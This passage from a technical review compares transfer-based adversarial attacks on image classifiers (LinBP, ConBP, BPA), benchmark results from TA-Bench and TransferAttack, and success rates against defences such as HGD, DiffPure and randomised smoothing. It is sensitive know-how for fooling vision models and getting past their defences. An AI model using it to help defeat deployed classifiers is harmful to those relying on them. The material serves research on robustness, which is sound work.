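They therefore receive a less damaged image and make less extreme predictions, closer to the victim's. In the same VGG-19 tests, ILPD's gradients agreed better with the victims' than I-FGSM's did, especially after the first 20 steps. The gates and predicted probabilities also matched the victims' better, and ILPD's success rate was 4.00 points higher after 100 steps.

### Why other interventions don't settle it

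Researchers can also deliberately change how closely a surrogate agrees with other models, but its smoothness tends to change too. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusts a surrogate to agree more closely with other models. The loss surface around its adversarial examples became flatter, although the PGD attack wasn't designed to find flat regions. The gradient also became smaller on clean images, on images with Gaussian noise and, most of all, on images already perturbed by PGD. A smaller gradient isn't necessarily steadier, since halving the loss halves the gradient everywhere without changing its direction. But the flatter surface makes it hard to attribute the improvement in transferability to agreement alone.

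The two properties don't always increase together. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that both correlate with transfer, but it also describes how training that makes a surrogate smoother can make its gradient less similar to the victim's. A wider gate in a replacement derivative might likewise make the gradient steadier while removing information it shares with the victim's.

Wang and colleagues offer a different measurement in support of BPA, which they call relevance:

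(J(x + ε·d) − J(x)) / ε

Here J is the surrogate's loss and d is the gradient, exact or modified. On 1,000 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues found a relevance of 149.23 for the exact gradient and 240.51 for BPA's. Relevance is computed without a victim model, so it doesn't measure agreement with other models. It also grows with the length of d. For a very small ε, it equals the dot product of d and the exact gradient, and no vector of the same length as the exact gradient gives a larger product than the exact gradient does. BPA's higher value must therefore come from a longer gradient or from a step large enough to switch gates.

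### An experiment that would decide

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report the cosine between a modified gradient and the victim model's gradient, and no such measurement for LinBP, ConBP or BPA seems to have been published. The measurement would require only trained networks and ordinary gradient computations.

The surrogates should include ResNet-50 and VGG-19, because LinBP and BPA behave differently on them. For each image, a researcher would compute the gradient with exact gates, LinBP, ConBP at several values of β, the SiLU gate alone, softmax pooling alone and the full BPA. They would average each gradient over 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 noisy copies of the image, once with noise far smaller than the budget and once with noise about as large as the budget. The victim's gradient needs averaging too, because its noise would otherwise lower every cosine similarity.

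If the curves for the exact and modified gradients meet as the number of copies grows, the replacement was removing gradient noise. If a gap remains, it was improving agreement with other models. If the curves meet only under the wider noise, that would point to gradient truncation, because wide noise opens gates that narrow noise leaves closed.

Measurements are needed during the attack as well as at the original image, because agreement changes as the attack proceeds and LinBP gains most over many steps. Each rule would have to be measured at the same sequence of partly perturbed images, or differences between the images would distort the comparison.

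To test whether the cosines explain transfer success, one can add random noise to LinBP's gradient until it is as unsteady as the exact gradient, then run the attack. If LinBP keeps most of its advantage, steadiness was not the main reason for it. The added noise should have the same mix of spatial frequencies as the noise in the surrogate's exact gradient, because an attack may average out fine-grained noise more easily than coarse noise.

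Pairs of networks whose units correspond, such as two copies fine-tuned from the same weights, allow an even simpler test of the smooth gates. The researcher records each surrogate unit's input z and whether the matching victim unit is open. At each z, the share of victim units that are open is the estimate of the victim's gate that minimises squared error. A share close to 1 at every z would favour LinBP, a jump from 0 to 1 at z = 0 would favour the exact gate, and a gradual rise would favour ConBP and show which β to use.

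## Comparisons by other groups, and tests on defended and newer models

Researchers who propose an attack also choose its settings and the attacks it is compared with, so comparisons under common settings are a useful check. Two large benchmarks include the attacks discussed here, but neither is fully independent. Li and colleagues, who created TA-Bench, include all three researchers who proposed LinBP. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared attacks using their TransferAttack code library in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, and Wang also led the work on BPA.

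| | TA-Bench | TransferAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Ten, including ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3 | ResNet-50 for most attacks |
| Victims | The nine other surrogates, 15 further networks and three adversarially trained ones | Seven ordinary networks and five defences |
| Images | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Budget and steps | 8/255, 100 steps | 16/255, 10 steps |
| Rules tested | LinBP and ConBP | LinBP and BPA |

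Neither benchmark compares ConBP with BPA. Li and colleagues also mention a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which evaluates how noticeable the perturbations are as well as how often the attacks succeed.

### LinBP and ConBP in TA-Bench

Li and colleagues tuned each attack separately for each surrogate, using 500 extra images, so LinBP's results are less likely to suffer from a poorly chosen starting layer for its linear backpropagation. They also resized and cropped the perturbed images using each victim model's usual preprocessing, which slightly weakens the attacks.

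The table gives transfer success rates, calculated as 100% minus the victim's accuracy, for the 15 victims not used for tuning. Seven are convolutional networks and eight are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them to one another through a mechanism called attention.

| Surrogate and attack | Unmodified | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, I-FGSM | 10.1% | 21.2% | 23.4% |
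| VGG-19, I-FGSM | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Inception v3, I-FGSM | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-50, stronger attack | 47.6% | 47.0% | 48.3% |
| VGG-19, stronger attack | 42.9% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Inception v3, stronger attack | 30.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% |

In the benchmark, ConBP beats LinBP with I-FGSM on all three surrogates, but only by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues had found a 10-point lead on ResNet-50 at nearly the same budget, using about a hundred images and older victim models.

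With VGG-19 as the surrogate, LinBP adds about five points to I-FGSM here, but it added less than one point to PGD in the BPA paper, where the baseline was higher. This supports the suspicion that the BPA paper tested LinBP with a poor choice of layers or too few steps.

Li and colleagues ran ten gradient-modifying attacks from ResNet-50 with I-FGSM against the 15 victims. FIA, which disrupts the intermediate features that matter most to the surrogate's prediction, ranked first, ConBP fourth and LinBP seventh. ILA and SGM both beat LinBP, whereas Guo and colleagues found the opposite in the original LinBP paper.

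The choice of victim models probably explains much of this reversal. Guo and colleagues tested five convolutional networks, whereas most of TA-Bench's victims are newer and many are transformers. Li and colleagues warn that testing only on older networks such as ResNet and Inception would lead to different conclusions. The low ranking is unlikely to reflect bias against LinBP, because the TA-Bench team includes the researchers who developed it.

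The stronger attack in the table randomly changes the image before each gradient computation by adding noise, removing patches of the perturbation, and resizing, padding, and shifting the image. It also uses a form of momentum. It computes only one gradient per step, yet it more than doubles the success rate that LinBP reaches with I-FGSM on ResNet-50.

Adding LinBP or ConBP to this attack changes the success rate by about one percentage point or less on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. On Inception v3, LinBP cuts the rate by more than half, and ConBP reduces it by less. In a separate test that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, LinBP lowers the success rate of examples made on ResNet-50 from 56.9% to 51.4% (calculated).

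A ceiling effect can't explain the missing gains, since the attack still fails on more than half of the images and SGM still adds 2.5 points on ResNet-50. The result fits the noise explanation, because random changes at successive steps average out some of the gradient's variation. But resizing and shifting the image might also bring the surrogate's gradient closer to other models' gradients, so the result doesn't rule out the agreement explanation.

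This result also contrasts with Guo and colleagues' own test, in which LinBP added almost 28 points to DI²-FGSM, an attack that uses random resizing and padding. That test used fewer kinds of random change and only convolutional victim models. LinBP's benefit therefore seems to depend on both the base attack and the victim models.

TA-Bench doesn't include BPA, but in the original paper Wang and colleagues combined BPA with SSA and four other image-changing attacks. One of these, SIN, averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness scales. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the calculated average success rate over nine victims was 39.1% for SIN alone, 45.1% with LinBP, 48.0% with SGM and 50.0% with BPA. BPA therefore gives a substantial gain when combined with SIN, as it did with SSA. The paper's results for DIM, TIM and DA are less reliable, because every DA row matches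 the corresponding DIM row to the second decimal, and BPA's TIM row is also identical to its DIM row.

### LinBP and BPA in TransferAttack

TransferAttack uses MI-FGSM as the base for attacks that modify the surrogate. Its success rates include every misclassified image, even any that the victim misclassified before the attack. The table averages its results across victims, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate in every case.

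| Method | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| SGM | 64.9% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| LinBP | 72.1% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| IAA | 70.5% | 33.1% | 36.2% |
| BPA | 92.1% | 58.0% | 51.9% |
| AWT | 89.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% |
| DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |

LinBP beats SGM on the convolutional victim models but not on the transformers, which fits the idea that newer victim models caused the reversal in TA-Bench. On one transformer, PiT, LinBP barely improves on unmodified MI-FGSM (22.7% compared with 22.5%).

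BPA has an average success rate of 66.5% and ranks fourth of the 17 methods for convolutional surrogates, while LinBP averages 46.6% and ties for fourteenth. These published averages also count success on the surrogate. BPA scores well above SGM and LinBP, the two other methods in the comparison that change only the backward pass.

The two leading methods change the surrogate's weights. DRA, which averages 86.4%, fine-tunes the network so that its gradients better match the data distribution. Adversarial weight tuning (AWT) is second at 74.4%. LLTA is third at 68.7%; it leaves the weights unchanged and combines random resizing and padding with learned settings for the skip connections.

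BPA's lead over LinBP is much larger here than in the original paper. The two sources have nearly the same baseline on Inception v3 at ε = 16/255:

| Inception v3 as the victim | Unmodified | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA paper, PGD | 36.4% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| TransferAttack, MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 47.5% | 84.9% |

Momentum may explain part of the change, since LinBP also gained less with MI-FGSM than with PGD in the BPA paper's main test. The settings for individual attacks may differ too. In TransferAttack, BPA fools its own surrogate on 96.2% of images and LinBP on 100%, so BPA's modified gradient may be further from the exact one. Both attacks ran for only ten steps, which puts LinBP at a disadvantage because it gains most over long runs. BPA's lead looks real, but a group with no connection to either method needs to confirm its size.

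Ten of the 19 attacks in the benchmark that transform the input image also beat BPA. The best of the 19, OPS, reaches 91.2% by combining image transformations with random perturbations. DIM, which only adds random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM, averages 49.6%, three points above LinBP.

These scores don't account for how much computation each attack needs. Many of the image-changing attacks average several gradients per step, while BPA needs only one. The benchmark also leaves out combinations of different types of attack, although an attacker can use BPA together with an image-changing attack. As of early 2026, BPA is still a competitive way to modify a ResNet-50 surrogate, while LinBP serves mainly as an older baseline.

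### Defended victims

Wang and colleagues tested BPA against six defences in their original paper, and TransferAttack covers three of these as well as two others:

- The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) tries to remove the perturbation before classification.
- The neural representation purifier (NRP) also cleans the image, using a network trained against perturbations that disrupt internal features.
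- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.
- DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The other defences are random resizing and padding, JPEG compression, a 2017 contest entry called NIPS-r3, and adversarial training. The table compares MI-FGSM with and without the modified gradients, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The first three columns of results come from the BPA paper and the last three from TransferAttack.

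| Defence | None, 8/255 | LinBP, 8/255 | BPA, 8/255 | None, 16/255 | LinBP, 16/255 | BPA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 16.64% | 21.98% | 34.30% | 17.9% | 19.9% | 76.3% |
| Resizing and padding | 8.04% | 10.32% | 17.84% | – | – | – |
| NIPS-r3 | 9.92% | 13.26% | 22.04% | – | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 16.68% | 20.56% | 30.86% | – | – | – |
| Randomised smoothing | 13.00% | 12.50% | 17.50% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 33.2% |
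| NRP | 13.32% | 13.22% | 15.96% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| DiffPure | – | – | – | 13.3% | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | – | 40.6% | 41.3% | 43.9% |

BPA is much more effective against HGD than against randomised smoothing in both sets of results. The BPA paper shows a similar contrast with VGG-19 as the surrogate, where BPA raised success from 9.12% to 24.36% against HGD and from 8.00% to 14.00% against randomised smoothing. HGD is a denoiser and may learn to remove only the kinds of perturbation in its training data, while randomised smoothing doesn't depend on recognising a particular pattern. Neither paper tests this explanation.

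The evidence on randomised smoothing is also less precise. In the BPA paper, the success rates against it for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test images instead of 5,000. A single rate near 15% would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 4.5-point gain at 8/255 is uncertain.

Most of the 40.6% for adversarial training probably consists of errors that the victim makes without an attack, because even plain I-FGSM, the weakest attack in TransferAttack's comparison of gradient-based methods, scores 39.7% against the same victim. BPA adds only 3.3 points to MI-FGSM on this victim, and LinBP adds 0.7.

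TA-Bench also tested more recent adversarially trained networks: a ConvNeXt-B, a Swin-B and a version of ViT-B. At 8/255, their average accuracy was 95.57% under I-FGSM from ResNet-50, 95.33% with LinBP and 95.41% with ConBP. With the stronger attack, all three figures were close to 94.2%, so LinBP and ConBP make almost no difference against these networks. An adversarially trained surrogate lowered their accuracy further, to 86.37%, probably because it learned features similar to theirs.

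DiffPure is harder to defeat than HGD, but BPA still more than doubles MI-FGSM's success rate against it. Two other transfer attacks do far better against DiffPure, with DRA reaching 75.3% and OPS 88.9%, both from a ResNet-50 surrogate.

### Surrogates without ReLU or max-pooling

The replacement rules are designed for surrogates with hard gates, such as ReLU and max-pooling. Many vision transformers, and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, use GELU and have no max-pooling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BPA may not apply directly to transformers for this reason, and suggest modifying the derivatives of other components, such as the softmax in attention.

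GELU's derivative is close to the one BPA uses in place of ReLU's. At an input of −0.2, GELU's is 0.34 and BPA's is 0.40, and at 2 both are about 1.09. EfficientNetV2 uses SiLU, whose derivative is the same as BPA's, and has no max-pooling, so BPA would not change its gradient.

Smooth gates alone do not make a surrogate transfer well. With unmodified I-FGSM, the seven TA-Bench surrogates that have only smooth activations succeed on between 3.6% and 10.5% of images against the 15 further victims, while ResNet-50, which has hard gates, reaches 10.1%. The networks differ in other ways too, but these results show no sign of a large advantage from smoothness alone.

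Li and colleagues did not run ConBP on these seven surrogates because the models have no ReLUs to smooth. They did run LinBP, which can still treat a smooth activation as linear in the backward pass. The success rates below are again calculated for the 15 further victims.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | With LinBP | Stronger attack | With LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 3.6% | 2.0% | 44.5% | 6.1% |
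| ConvNeXt-B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 57.5% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 57.9% | 47.0% |
| DeiT-B | 6.3% | 5.6% | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| BEiT-B | 7.3% | 5.0% | 57.7% | 45.2% |
| Swin-B | 4.1% | 3.3% | 51.3% | 26.0% |
| Mixer-B | 4.1% | 2.9% | 32.6% | 10.2% |

LinBP makes I-FGSM worse on every one of these surrogates. It also weakens the stronger attack on six of them, but on ConvNeXt-B it raises that attack's success rate by almost 12 points, to the highest of any method Li and colleagues tested on these victims. The reason is unclear. ConvNeXt and the transformers both have smooth activations inside residual branches, so that feature alone can't explain the difference. Still, the result shows that a more linear backward pass can sometimes help even when the original gates are smooth.

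Attacks designed for transformers usually change other parts of the backward pass. One, PNA, ignores the gradient through the attention weights. Combined with the stronger attack, it raises success on the same 15 victims from 51.2% to 62.3% with DeiT-B as the surrogate and from 51.3% to 64.0% with Swin-B, but lowers it from 57.9% to 55.6% with ViT-B (calculated). Another, virtual dense connections (VDC), leaves the forward pass unchanged and adds routes for the gradient between layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe ten attacks for transformers, none of which uses the modified softmax derivative suggested in the BPA paper.

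These methods need a surrogate with hard gates, but they can attack victims without them. In TransferAttack, applying BPA to a ResNet-50 surrogate raises the attack success rate from 14.5% to 41.4% against ViT, and from 26.2% to 75.1% against Visformer, which mixes convolutions with attention. All of these victims are image classifiers, and neither benchmark tests the attacks on vision-language models.
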